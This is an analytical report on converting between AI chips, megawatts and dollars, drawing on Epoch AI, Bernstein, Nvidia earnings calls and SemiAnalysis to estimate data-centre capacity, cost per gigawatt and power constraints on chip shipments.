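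The agreement with the 40% trend is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing power from their power capacity and the chips it thinks they contain. Stargate Abilene, for example, had 824 MW of IT power in November 2026, and Epoch had projected about 1 million H100-equivalents for that month. That is 1,210 per megawatt, exactly the GB200's figure in the table. The ratio of the two trends therefore mostly reflects the chip efficiencies Epoch assumed. Colossus 1 and 2 are exceptions, because their owner disclosed how many chips of each type they hold.

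The compute trend is also uncertain. It is based on about ten records, and when Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates to reflect possible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

The site with the most power capacity doesn't necessarily have the most computing power. Epoch AI's November ranking put Amazon's New Carlisle campus ahead of Colossus 2 in power, but at the Trainium2 rate, New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would provide about 780,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 30% fewer than Colossus 2.

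Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend around the end of that year, when very large campuses such as Meta's Hyperion are due. It projects that Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If this refers to the same stage of construction as the 1,632 MW that Epoch projects for 2028, each megawatt would provide about 2,270 H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as with GB200s. The return to trend in computing power therefore depends on both a new generation of chips and more electricity.

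### Where peak operations per second mislead

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which is a fairly good guide to performance in large training runs but can be a poor one for inference. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. Memory speed can therefore matter more than arithmetic speed.

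Replacing every Nvidia H100 on a site with an H200 could nearly double the site's output of text without changing its megawatts or its H100-equivalents. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has more and faster memory. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, it handles up to 1.9 times as much work when running Llama 70B, a language model from Meta. Yet an H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI gives the two chips the same server power.

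AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps and depend even more on memory, which peak FLOP per second doesn't measure. An agent keeps returning to a growing record of its earlier work, and the system saves time by storing the intermediate results for that text instead of recalculating them. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations can fill a chip's fast memory with these results, so the system has to move them to slower memory or pass them between chips.

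Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to address the problem. The index compares chips by their memory and their links to other chips, as well as by their arithmetic. Epoch combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The average H100-equivalent therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. If compute per watt also improved by 40%, the agent capacity of an average megawatt grew about 2.5×. Projecting this rate several years ahead would be risky, because it covers only one year and part of the growth may come from a one-time move to systems that connect many more chips.

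Another approach is to measure output per megawatt directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, replays real coding tasks on a system and counts how many agents the system can serve at once per megawatt of measured power while meeting set speed targets. NVIDIA says its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its Hopper chips. The GB300's peak 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt is only about 1.7 times as high.

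The gain for most users is probably somewhere in between. The 20× is a vendor's best case, and Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis developed the benchmark in collaboration with Nvidia. The speed targets may also widen the gap, because an older system that barely meets them will support very few agents, even if it could do plenty of slower work. Still, anyone who converts megawatts into H100-equivalents and then into a number of AI agents will probably underestimate how quickly that number grows.

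### What a fixed megawatt allows over time

A company that can't get more electricity can still increase its computing power by replacing its chips with more efficient ones. If compute per watt improved 40% a year, its computing power could grow 1.4× a year. That is far slower than OpenAI's fourfold growth, but it compounds to 3.8× in four years.

If a fleet's owner replaces its chips gradually, its computing power grows at the same rate as if all its chips were always the newest, but from a lower starting point. Suppose the owner replaces a quarter of the chips, by power, every year. At any time some of the chips are new and others are one, two or three years old, and together they provide about 65% of the computing power that the newest chips would provide with the same electricity. If the owner stops replacing chips, computing power stops growing.

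Refitting a site means replacing its computers while keeping the building, substations and grid connection. A site with 1 GW of IT power filled with H100s provides 688,000 H100-equivalents, and replacing them with GB200s would raise this to 1.21 million. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking account for $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT power. Chip costs per watt have stayed almost flat, so a refit should cost roughly another $26 billion.

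Whether a refit is worth the money depends on the age of the old chips. A refit saves the $12 billion that a new site and building would cost, but it gives up the computing power of the chips it removes. Going from H100s to GB200s adds a net 520,000 H100-equivalents for $26 billion, or about $50,000 each. A new site adds all 1.21 million for $38 billion, or about $31,000 each. If the old chips still work and have no resale value, a refit is cheaper per unit of computing power added only when the new chips are at least 3.2 times as efficient. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, that takes about three and a half years. Until then, a company that can get more power would do better to build a new site and keep the old chips running, while one that can't has reason to refit much sooner.

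Older buildings may also be unable to use all of their power for new chips, because Blackwell racks need liquid cooling and far more power than ordinary racks. The owner would then have to also replace some of the cooling and electrical equipment, adding to the $26 billion, or leave some of the power unused. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data-centre buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but it expects this design to become less viable as power densities rise.

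## Converting dollars of chips into megawatts

A forecaster who knows only a chipmaker's revenue or a cloud company's capital budget can still estimate capacity by dividing by the cost per gigawatt, which is the capital needed to build and fill 1 GW:

dollars ÷ cost per gigawatt = gigawatts

The two dollar figures must cover the same things. A cost per gigawatt can include only the accelerators, all the IT equipment, or the whole site with its buildings, cooling and electrical plant. These costs differ widely in an autumn 2025 estimate by Bernstein, an investment research firm. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com summary of the estimate, a gigawatt of Blackwell capacity costs about $35 billion, or $5.9 million for each rack of 72 GPUs. The GPUs account for 39% of that, or about $14 billion. All the computing hardware, including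 the GPUs, costs $3.4 million per rack, or about $20 billion per gigawatt. The other $15 billion pays for physical infrastructure such as generators, transformers, backup power and cooling.

At these prices, $100 billion would buy the GPUs for 7 GW, all the computing hardware for 5 GW, or 2.9 GW of finished sites.

### The main estimates

Chip companies usually talk about their own revenue per gigawatt. In August 2025, on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt site costs $50–60 billion, of which Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion. Three months later, on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $20–25 billion for Hopper, about $30 billion for Blackwell, and more for Rubin, the next generation. By August 2026, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the figures had dropped to $18 billion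 for Hopper and $25 billion for Blackwell. The company put Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera CPUs, at $40 billion, and Huang put the whole site at $60 billion.

Press reports attribute another estimate for Vera Rubin, $47 billion per gigawatt for the whole site, to both Bernstein and Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn. Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, credits Liu, whose calculation includes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, an annual electricity bill of $1.3 billion, and depreciation of six times that. All of these numbers match Bernstein's report of June 8, 2026, and Bernstein's 2025 analysis gave the same electricity bill. Liu was probably repeating Bernstein's estimate, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

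Bernstein cites company comments that put the revenue available to AMD and Broadcom at roughly $15–20 billion per gigawatt. Chen (2026), in *Semicon China 2026*, reports a later figure from AMD vice president Mario Morales of roughly $25 billion "in facilities" per gigawatt, which could mean almost any of the scopes above.

| Date | Source | Chips | What the money covers | $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
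| Aug 2025 | Nvidia | not specified | whole site | 50–60 |
| Aug 2025 | Nvidia | not specified | Nvidia's products | about 35 |
| Autumn 2025 | Bernstein | Blackwell | whole site | about 35 |
| Autumn 2025 | AMD and Broadcom, cited by Bernstein | their own | the seller's revenue | 15–20 |
| Nov 2025 | Nvidia | Hopper | Nvidia's products | 20–25 |
| Nov 2025 | Nvidia | Blackwell | Nvidia's products | about 30 |
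| Mar 2026 | AMD's Morales, in Chen | not specified | "facilities" | about 25 |
| June 2026 | Bernstein; also Foxconn's Liu, in Mujtaba | Vera Rubin | whole site | up to 47 |
| Aug 2026 | Nvidia | Hopper | Nvidia's products | 18 |
| Aug 2026 | Nvidia | Blackwell | Nvidia's products | 25 |
| Aug 2026 | Nvidia | Vera Rubin | Nvidia's products | 40 |
| Aug 2026 | Nvidia | Vera Rubin | whole site | 60 |
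| Undated | Epoch AI | Blackwell | servers and networking, per GW of IT power | 26 |
| Undated | Epoch AI | Blackwell | whole site, per GW of IT power | 38 |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from differences between chip generations. Bernstein thought that Nvidia's $50–60 billion was "looking ahead to future GPU cycles", and Nvidia's later figures support this. The $35 billion that Huang gave for Nvidia's products in 2025 falls between the company's 2026 figures for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

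Much of the remaining gap disappears if Nvidia means IT power and Bernstein means facility power. Bernstein seems to count everything the site draws, because its electricity bill of $1.3 billion is what 1 GW costs when it runs all year at the firm's assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia doesn't specify which it means. If it means IT power and the peak PUE is 1.2, its $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell becomes $21 billion per gigawatt of facility power, close to Bernstein's $20 billion for computing hardware. The $40 billion for Vera Rubin becomes $33 billion, against $32 billion for Liu's 3,557 racks, and the $60 billion for the site becomes $50 billion, against $47 billion. These comparisons are loose because Nvidia doesn't make everything in a rack, but IT power fits best.

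Chip designers' profit margins also affect the cost per gigawatt. In Bernstein's analysis, Nvidia's gross profit accounts for $10 billion of the $35 billion total, or about 29%. Bernstein estimates that a site filled with custom chips, whose designers earn lower margins, costs about 19% less, which would be $28 billion per gigawatt. A forecaster who applies a rate for Nvidia hardware to Google's spending on TPUs will therefore get too few gigawatts.

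Even estimates for the same rack vary. Mujtaba also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of around $8 million for a Vera Rubin rack. At that price, with Liu's other numbers unchanged, the site would cost $43 billion.

### More dollars per gigawatt, fewer per unit of compute

Newer chips cost more per watt but deliver more computing power per dollar. At Nvidia's August 2026 rates, a gigawatt of IT power filled with Hopper chips brings the company $18 billion and provides 688,000 H100-equivalents, at about $26,000 each. A gigawatt of GB200s brings in 39% more revenue, $25 billion, but provides 1.21 million H100-equivalents, so each one costs about $21,000, or 21% less.

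A buyer with a fixed supply of power has good reason to pay the higher price. Choosing GB200s over H100s for a 1 GW site costs an extra $7 billion and adds about 520,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $13,000 each. That is half the average price, and the extra computing power needs no additional land, buildings or grid connection. Huang made this argument in November 2025, saying that a customer with 1 GW still has only 1 GW, so performance per watt translates directly into revenue. This also lets Nvidia raise its price per watt with each generation, as long as performance per watt rises faster.

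At $40 billion per gigawatt, Vera Rubin would have to provide more than 1,940 H100-equivalents per megawatt to be cheaper per unit of compute than a GB200. The 2,270 per megawatt implied by Epoch AI's projection for Meta's Hyperion campus exceeds that, but the projection doesn't depend on Vera Rubin in particular. Nvidia claims far larger gains on inference, with 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra and a cost per token 35 times lower. These two figures can't come from the same comparison, because if a megawatt costs more to equip and produces 30 times as many tokens, the cost per token must fall by less than a factor of 30.

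Part of the increase from Blackwell to Vera Rubin comes from Nvidia selling more of what goes into a site. The $40 billion includes CPUs, several kinds of networking, and inference chips from Groq, whose technology Nvidia has licensed. Another part comes from rising component costs, which can raise the cost per gigawatt even when the chips stay the same. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would go higher in 2027, and that Nvidia's own price increases would take effect in the quarter starting in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and that multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase.

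Epoch AI's finding that chip costs per watt have stayed almost flat may no longer hold. Refitting a site with GB200s costs about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Refitting it with Vera Rubin racks at Liu's price would cost about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power, assuming a PUE of 1.2.

### From Nvidia's revenue to gigawatts

Nvidia (2026) reported $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue for the fiscal year that ended on January 25, 2026, mostly from Blackwell systems. At $25 billion per gigawatt, that revenue corresponds to 7.7 GW of IT power, or 9 to 11 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. Huang's November 2025 figure of $30 billion per gigawatt would lower the IT power to 6.5 GW. Dividing by $60 billion, the cost per gigawatt of a whole site, would give 3.2 GW, which is too low because Nvidia's revenue doesn't include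 the building.

Chip counts provide a rough check. In the first nine months of that fiscal year, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $131.4 billion, which converts to 5.3 GW. By Epoch AI's model, Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, and at 2,090 W each these need 5.3 GW of IT power. The exact match is partly luck, since the revenue includes some Hopper chips and the count includes Blackwells sold before the fiscal year began. Huang's count of 3 million would give 6.3 GW. If he was right, Nvidia earned less than $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwells on average. That is plausible, because Nvidia describes its figures as a "revenue opportunity", and some customers buy their networking or other parts elsewhere.

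When Nvidia sells two chip generations in volume, its revenue has to be split by generation before it is converted to megawatts. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that nearly $20 billion of the quarter's revenue came from Rubin and $2.4 billion from Hopper products shipped to China. The table counts the rest as Blackwell revenue.

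| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | $ billion per GW | GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 20.0 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Hopper, shipped to China | 2.4 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 85.2 | 25 | 3.4 |
| Total | 107.6 | 26.6 (average) | 4.0 |

Nvidia's revenue in the three previous quarters was about $62 billion, $75 billion and $89 billion, which brings the year's total to $334 billion. Converting those three quarters at the Blackwell rate puts the year's sales at about 13 GW of IT power, or 16 to 18 GW of facility power. Converting the whole year at the Vera Rubin rate would give just over 8 GW.

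Sales to Nvidia's smaller customers provide another check. Nvidia said that neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would go from about 3 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 GW at the end of 2026. The segment that contains them brought Nvidia roughly $120 billion between February and October 2026, which converts to 4.8 GW at the Blackwell rate. That is close to the 5 GW increase, although the segment also includes industrial and enterprise customers.

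These totals cover Nvidia alone, which accounted for about three-fifths of the power needed by the chips sold through 2025. They also measure the power that new chips need, which can differ from new site capacity. Nvidia's revenue rises without adding megawatts at a site when the owner replaces old GPUs or buys spare parts and networking for existing clusters. A chip sold in October may also not run until the following year.

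### From a budget to gigawatts

Suppose a group of companies spends $350 billion on Blackwell sites in one year. At Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt, they get 10 GW. The next year they spend 70% more, or $595 billion. If they have switched to Vera Rubin at $47 billion per gigawatt, which is 34% more, they get 12.7 GW, while a forecaster who kept the Blackwell rate would expect 17 GW. The capacity added each year grows by 27%, because 1.70 ÷ 1.34 is about 1.27.

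At Nvidia's own rates, the gap between revenue growth and gigawatt growth is even larger. In August 2026, the company expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and it has since raised that forecast. If data-centre revenue grew by 70% from the past year's $334 billion and all of it came from Vera Rubin, it would reach $568 billion, or 14.2 GW, only 8% more than the past year's 13.1 GW. The actual increase will probably be larger, since Nvidia will keep selling some Blackwells, but a forecaster who assumed that gigawatts grow as fast as revenue would be far off. The new chips' computing power would still grow much faster than their gigawatts, because they do more computing per watt.

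Capital budgets need more adjustment than chip revenue does. Nvidia expects the five largest cloud companies to spend nearly $800 billion on capital investments in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If all of the 2026 money went into complete AI sites, it would pay for 23 GW at $35 billion per gigawatt, 17 GW at $47 billion, or 13 GW at $60 billion. The 13 GW figure is probably IT power, so it corresponds to about 16 GW of facility power with a PUE of 1.2. All three estimates are upper limits because these companies also spend on things such as ordinary cloud servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

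Leasing, by contrast, raises the gigawatts per dollar of capital spending, because a company that rents a finished building pays up front only for its own servers and other IT equipment. Timing also affects the ratio. A company may pay for land and a shell one year, install chips the next, and start using them the year after, so a fast-growing budget includes a lot of money for sites that haven't opened.

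Forecasters can also convert gigawatts back into dollars to test a power forecast. At the event that Chen covered, AMD's Morales said that AI-driven computing would bring total demand to about 700 GW by 2030. At his own $25 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $17.5 trillion, but he put global capital spending for 2026 at $650 billion in the same talk. Huang's 2025 projection of $3–4 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years would buy only 50 to 80 GW at his $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Mujtaba reports a projection of 174 GW for all computing in 2030, up from 68 GW in 2024. This requires about 18 GW a year, which would cost roughly $850 billion annually if every gigawatt were a Vera Rubin site. The largest companies already spend close to that amount.

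### What a gigawatt costs per year

Most of the capital goes into equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete within several years, whereas electricity is a continuing expense. To compare the two, Epoch AI models the annual cost of a site with 1 GW of IT power that is owned by a large US cloud company. The site is filled with GB200 racks and draws all its power from the grid. Its annual cost is $8.5 billion, or $8.5 million per megawatt.

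The model turns each capital cost into an annual one with a capital recovery factor, the yearly payment that would repay one dollar with interest over the life of the asset. For a discount rate *r* and a life of *n* years:

capital recovery factor = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Epoch multiplies its capital costs of $26 billion for servers and networking by 0.24, and $12 billion for facilities by 0.13. The two results make up most of the total.

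| Item | Capital, $ billion | Recovery factor | Annual cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 26 | 0.24 | 6.2 |
| Building and site | 12 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | – | – | 0.6 |
| Maintenance, staff, water, taxes and rounding | – | – | about 0.1 |
| Total | 38 | – | 8.5 |

The electricity cost is calculated from four of Epoch's inputs. The site has 1 GW of IT power, an average PUE of 1.14 and average utilisation of 71%, so it draws about 810 MW on average, or 7.1 million MWh over 8,760 hours. The electricity price is 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of state industrial prices weighted by the number of data-centre projects in each state. This gives an annual bill of $590 million, about 7% of the total annual cost.

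Bernstein's $1.3 billion electricity bill is more than twice Epoch's because it assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1.8 times Epoch's, and a site that draws its full gigawatt all year, 1.2 times Epoch's average draw. If Epoch's model used Bernstein's bill, electricity would be 14% of the total. Liu's numbers give the same share, since his depreciation is six times the electricity bill, which makes electricity one-seventh of the two combined. He gets his $7.8 billion of depreciation by writing off the whole $47 billion evenly over six years, and he doesn't include the cost of capital.

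The annual cost depends far more on how long the chips last than on the price of power. Epoch finds that it would be about $13 billion if IT equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. The $6 billion difference is ten times the electricity bill. Epoch's factor of 0.24 is consistent with a discount rate of around 9% and a life of about five and a half years.

Recent rental prices suggest that chips can stay valuable for at least that long. Observer reports that Kress said customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. But demand exceeded supply in 2026, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz told Observer that nobody knows how long owners can charge such prices. A company that runs short of power might also replace working chips early to get more computing from the same site, which would raise its annual cost.

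Epoch's earlier version of the model, for a 100 MW site with H100 servers, gave a cost of $10.8 million per megawatt. Epoch changed the site's size and several cost estimates as well as the chips, so the drop to $8.5 million doesn't mean that Blackwell sites are cheaper to own. For a Vera Rubin site at Liu's prices, Epoch's recovery factors and electricity price would give about $10 billion a year per gigawatt of facility power, and electricity's share of the cost would drop to about 5%.

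Electricity is such a small share of a company's total cost that paying double for it would raise that total by only 7%. But being willing to pay more doesn't guarantee that the power will be available.

### Deals stated in gigawatts

AI developers and their suppliers often announce deals in gigawatts instead of chips or dollars. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced plans for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, 6 GW of AMD GPUs, and 10 GW of accelerators that it is designing with Broadcom. Anthropic has similar deals with Google and Amazon, and in November 2025 Nvidia announced a deal to supply Anthropic with an initial 1 GW.

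Companies state such deals in gigawatts partly because the deals last longer than a generation of chips. When the companies sign, nobody knows how many chips they will need in 2029, how fast those chips will be, or what they will cost, but the size of a gigawatt will not change. Companies also plan sites in gigawatts. Huang said in August 2026 that customers now have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

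A capacity in gigawatts does not determine the price or number of chips. At its August 2026 rates, Nvidia would receive $250 billion for 10 GW of Blackwells or $400 billion for 10 GW of Vera Rubins. AMD's 6 GW would bring it $90–120 billion at the rates Bernstein cites. At about 3 kW of facility power per GPU, 10 GW would run 3.3 million Blackwells, but it would run only 2.6 million Rubins at Liu's 3,557 racks per gigawatt, with 72 GPUs in each.

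Conversely, when a deal specifies the number of chips, the power it needs depends on which chips they are. Amazon's cloud division agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, which would take about 6 GW of facility power if they were all Blackwells and nearly 8 GW if they were all Rubins.

A deal's size in gigawatts is a poor guide to what either side must do. OpenAI's 10 GW plan with Nvidia began as a letter of intent. OpenAI's deal with AMD starts with 1 GW, and OpenAI earns the right to buy AMD shares as it deploys more. This gives OpenAI an incentive to continue but doesn't oblige it to reach 6 GW. In August 2026, Nvidia put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW of Nvidia hardware. That total includes both firm orders and intentions, and Nvidia didn't say how much of each.

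Other arrangements are more binding but commit the parties to different things. Through a partnership with SoftBank's energy business, Nvidia has secured land, power and buildings at the Portsmouth campus, where it expects an initial 4.25 GW for OpenAI. The commitment covers the site, which could last 20 years and house several generations of chips. Nvidia expects about 1.5 million GPUs per generation, which works out to about 2.8 kW per GPU. For some neoclouds, Nvidia offers a take-or-pay commitment, agreeing to pay for part of a facility's capacity even if that capacity goes unused. This guarantees the owner some income and helps it borrow, but it doesn't guarantee that the facility will open on time.

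OpenAI's three deals from autumn 2025 total 26 GW, almost 14 times the 1.9 GW of capacity it had at the end of that year. At $35–60 billion per gigawatt, the complete sites would cost between $0.9 trillion and $1.6 trillion. Adding site deals to this total would probably count some capacity twice, since the hardware at Portsmouth may be part of what OpenAI has already agreed to buy from Nvidia. A forecaster can reasonably treat the 26 GW as what OpenAI hoped to build, but should not count any of it as capacity until there is a site with a power supply, financing and a delivery date for the chips.

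## Limiting chip shipments by power, and power forecasts by chip supply

Forecasters convert between chips and megawatts in both directions. Some estimate how much power capacity developers will add in a year and conclude that chipmakers can't sell more chips than that capacity can run. Others estimate how many chips the factories can make and calculate how much power AI will need.

### The cap on shipments

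The argument that power limits chip sales has three premises:

- A chip is useless without power.
- Developers can energise only so much capacity in a year.
- Buyers won't keep buying chips they can't run.

Suppose developers bring 15 GW of facility power online in a year and each chip needs 3 kW, roughly the figure for a Blackwell GPU including its share of the site's other power use. They can then install 5 million chips. If chipmakers had planned to ship 7 million, those would need 21 GW, and 2 million chips would have no power. If the premises hold exactly, buyers cancel the orders for those 2 million and shipments fall to 5 million.

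In practice, shipments can exceed 5 million for a while:

shipments = (new capacity + capacity freed by retired chips) ÷ power per chip + growth in the number of chips waiting

Buyers could store the extra chips, but this mostly changes when chips ship. If developers add another 15 GW the following year, the 2 million stored chips will use 6 GW, leaving room for 3 million new ones. Chipmakers would then ship 7 million chips in the first year and 3 million in the second, the same 10 million as without a stockpile. Storage is also expensive. At the recovery factor of 0.24 that Epoch uses for IT equipment, a $40,000 GPU costs its owner about $9,600 a year even in a warehouse, so 2 million of them would cost about $19 billion a year.

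Large stocks of unused chips exist. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who were waiting for export approval. Those chips would need about 1.2 GW of facility power, but they were held back by export rules rather than a lack of electricity. Nvidia's inventory also excludes any chips that customers have bought and stored.

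Installation delays can make shipments exceed installations even if nobody is deliberately stockpiling chips. If chips take a quarter to install, the chips that start running in a calendar year are those shipped from the previous October through September. If sales double every year, a year with 5 million installations would have about 5.9 million shipments. If sales were flat, the two numbers would be equal. A firm limit on power would therefore close most of this gap by slowing sales growth.

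Ordinary retirements free little power because most AI chips are new, but owners can free much more by retiring chips early. To run the extra 2 million Blackwells, they would have to switch off about 3.5 million H100s. They would gain 5.1 million H100-equivalents and lose 3.5 million, so the 2 million chips they bought would add only 30% as much computing power as they would at a site with spare capacity. Replacing A100s would be a better trade, since they deliver half as much computing power per watt as H100s.

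A power limit in one country may only change where the chips go. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) notes that customers outside the United States provided 53% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. IFP, a US think tank, argues that memory and chip-packaging shortages affect builders everywhere, while power is the main technological barrier in the United States. If the 15 GW in the example covers only the United States, buyers elsewhere could take the other 2 million chips, provided they have 6 GW to spare. Export controls limit which countries can buy them, though. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, judged China the best country at building new power generation, but US rules kept it from importing most advanced AI chips.

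New capacity isn't entirely fixed either. Buyers can do little to increase it within a year, since the wait for a transformer is more than 160 weeks, according to Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor's research memo. Over several years, though, they can pay suppliers to expand. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at only about 7% of a data centre's cost. The three largest gas-turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines that can generate around 100 GW. If cloud companies paid double to get them sooner, the extra $100 billion would equal about 20 years of the makers' capital spending. A cap on shipments is therefore much more believable for next year than for 2030.

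### Comparing chips with sites

SemiAnalysis makes a more detailed version of the argument by comparing chip shipments with individual data centres, a method Patel and colleagues described in March 2024. To estimate demand, they forecast shipments of each accelerator model and multiply them by the IT power each chip needs. They put this at 1,389 W for an H100, so a cluster of 20,480 H100s needs 28.4 MW.

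To estimate supply, they tracked more than 3,500 data centres in North America, including sites under construction, and used regional totals from the research firm Structure Research for the rest of the world. They could then compare the power each company's chips need with the capacity of its sites. A company without enough capacity has to lease space, delay installation or buy fewer chips.

National totals can hide these shortages. A company can't use another's spare capacity unless the two agree on a lease, and many older buildings can't deliver enough power to each rack. Patel and colleagues put the limit in traditional leased data centres at 12–15 kW per rack, and a single server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kW. Meta halted planned data centres to redesign them for AI.

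SemiAnalysis forecast that the world's data centres would need 96 GW of IT power by 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, and that AI would use about 40 GW of it. Capacity would have to grow 25% a year, compared with 12–15% before. At the old rate it would have reached 69 to 75 GW by 2026, leaving a gap of 21 to 27 GW. That gap is calculated from the published growth rates. SemiAnalysis's own site-by-site comparison is available only to paying subscribers.

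The forecast's figures for AI are inconsistent. Patel and colleagues attributed 90% of the growth to AI, which would be 42 GW, but their total for AI in 2026 is smaller than that.

The 40 GW forecast for AI has nevertheless held up well, at least for chips sold. The chips in Epoch's sales data through 2025 need about 21 GW of IT power. Nvidia sold another 13 GW in the year to October 2026, at its own rates per gigawatt. If Nvidia still accounts for about three-fifths of the total, all makers together sold about 22 GW that year. That brings the cumulative total to roughly 42 GW, though some of those chips won't be running yet.

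SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* now covers more than 6,000 facilities, with forecasts to 2032. Analysts follow each site from land purchases and permits, through construction visible in satellite images, to the power connection recorded in utility filings. They also compare the supply of power and buildings with that of memory, processor dies and packaging to find which will run out first. By their estimates, some operators are "massively short" of power for the chips they are due to receive.

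### Shortfall estimates

For the United States as a whole, SemiAnalysis compares the power it expects data centres to need with spare grid capacity and new grid supply. It expects on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028, and the market for on-site generation equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. A shortfall in grid power therefore doesn't necessarily leave chips unused. The 50 GW of equipment would power less than 50 GW of new data centres, because owners often install spare generators, as at Colossus 2.

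IFP compares growth of more than 130 GW in global AI power demand by 2030 with forecast growth of 30 GW in US generation, much of which AI data centres couldn't use. Because the first number is global and the second covers only the US, their difference isn't a US shortfall. If half of the demand growth took place in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes in its own projections, US demand would grow by 65 GW, at least 35 GW more than the new generation available to meet it.

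These estimates measure the gap between planned demand and expected supply. The gap can't appear in later data on installed capacity, because every running chip has a power source. By then, buyers will have closed it by building their own generation, moving projects abroad or ordering fewer chips. A forecaster who subtracts the shortfall from expected chip sales assumes that buyers will close the whole gap by ordering fewer chips.

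### From packaging wafers to power

Forecasters can also infer power demand from chip production. In *Artificial intelligence*, the Joule paper that w.media summarised, de Vries-Gao (2025) estimates AI's power demand from TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging process that joins processors and memory on a silicon base. Nearly all leading accelerators use CoWoS. TSMC said throughout 2023 and 2024 that it couldn't meet demand, so its capacity is a reasonable guide to how many chips were produced.

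Analysts put that capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. De Vries-Gao takes analysts' estimates of the shares used by Nvidia and AMD, then calculates how many chips fit on each wafer.

| Chips | Packaging wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips made | Rating | Summed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 | 400 W | 0.31 GW |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 | 700 W | 0.56 GW |
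| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,337,000 | 700 W | 2.34 GW |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 | 700 W | 0.21 GW |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 | 500 W | 0.08 GW |
| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 | 750 W | 0.29 GW |
| Total | 256,559 | – | 5.8 million | – | 3.8 GW |

The number of Blackwells per wafer is a cautious guess. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated 14, but using that figure would add only 0.2 GW. The remaining wafers are a bigger source of uncertainty, because Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of the total. De Vries-Gao assumes that the rest produced chips with the same total rating per wafer, which raises the sum to 6.7 GW. The 12 GW of systems and the average draw of up to 9.4 GW that w.media reported are based on this sum. The low end of the range for average draw, 5.3 GW, covers Nvidia and AMD alone.

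De Vries-Gao calculated that if TSMC doubled its packaging capacity again in 2025, AI systems could draw 23 GW by the end of the year, including 12.8 GW for the chips alone. These are average draws, while Epoch's 11.8 GW is a sum of chip ratings, so the two chip figures aren't comparable. Removing the allowances for utilisation and PUE converts the 12.8 GW to 16.4 GW of chip ratings. Removing only the utilisation allowance from the 23 GW gives about 35 GW of facility power, compared with Epoch's 30 GW.

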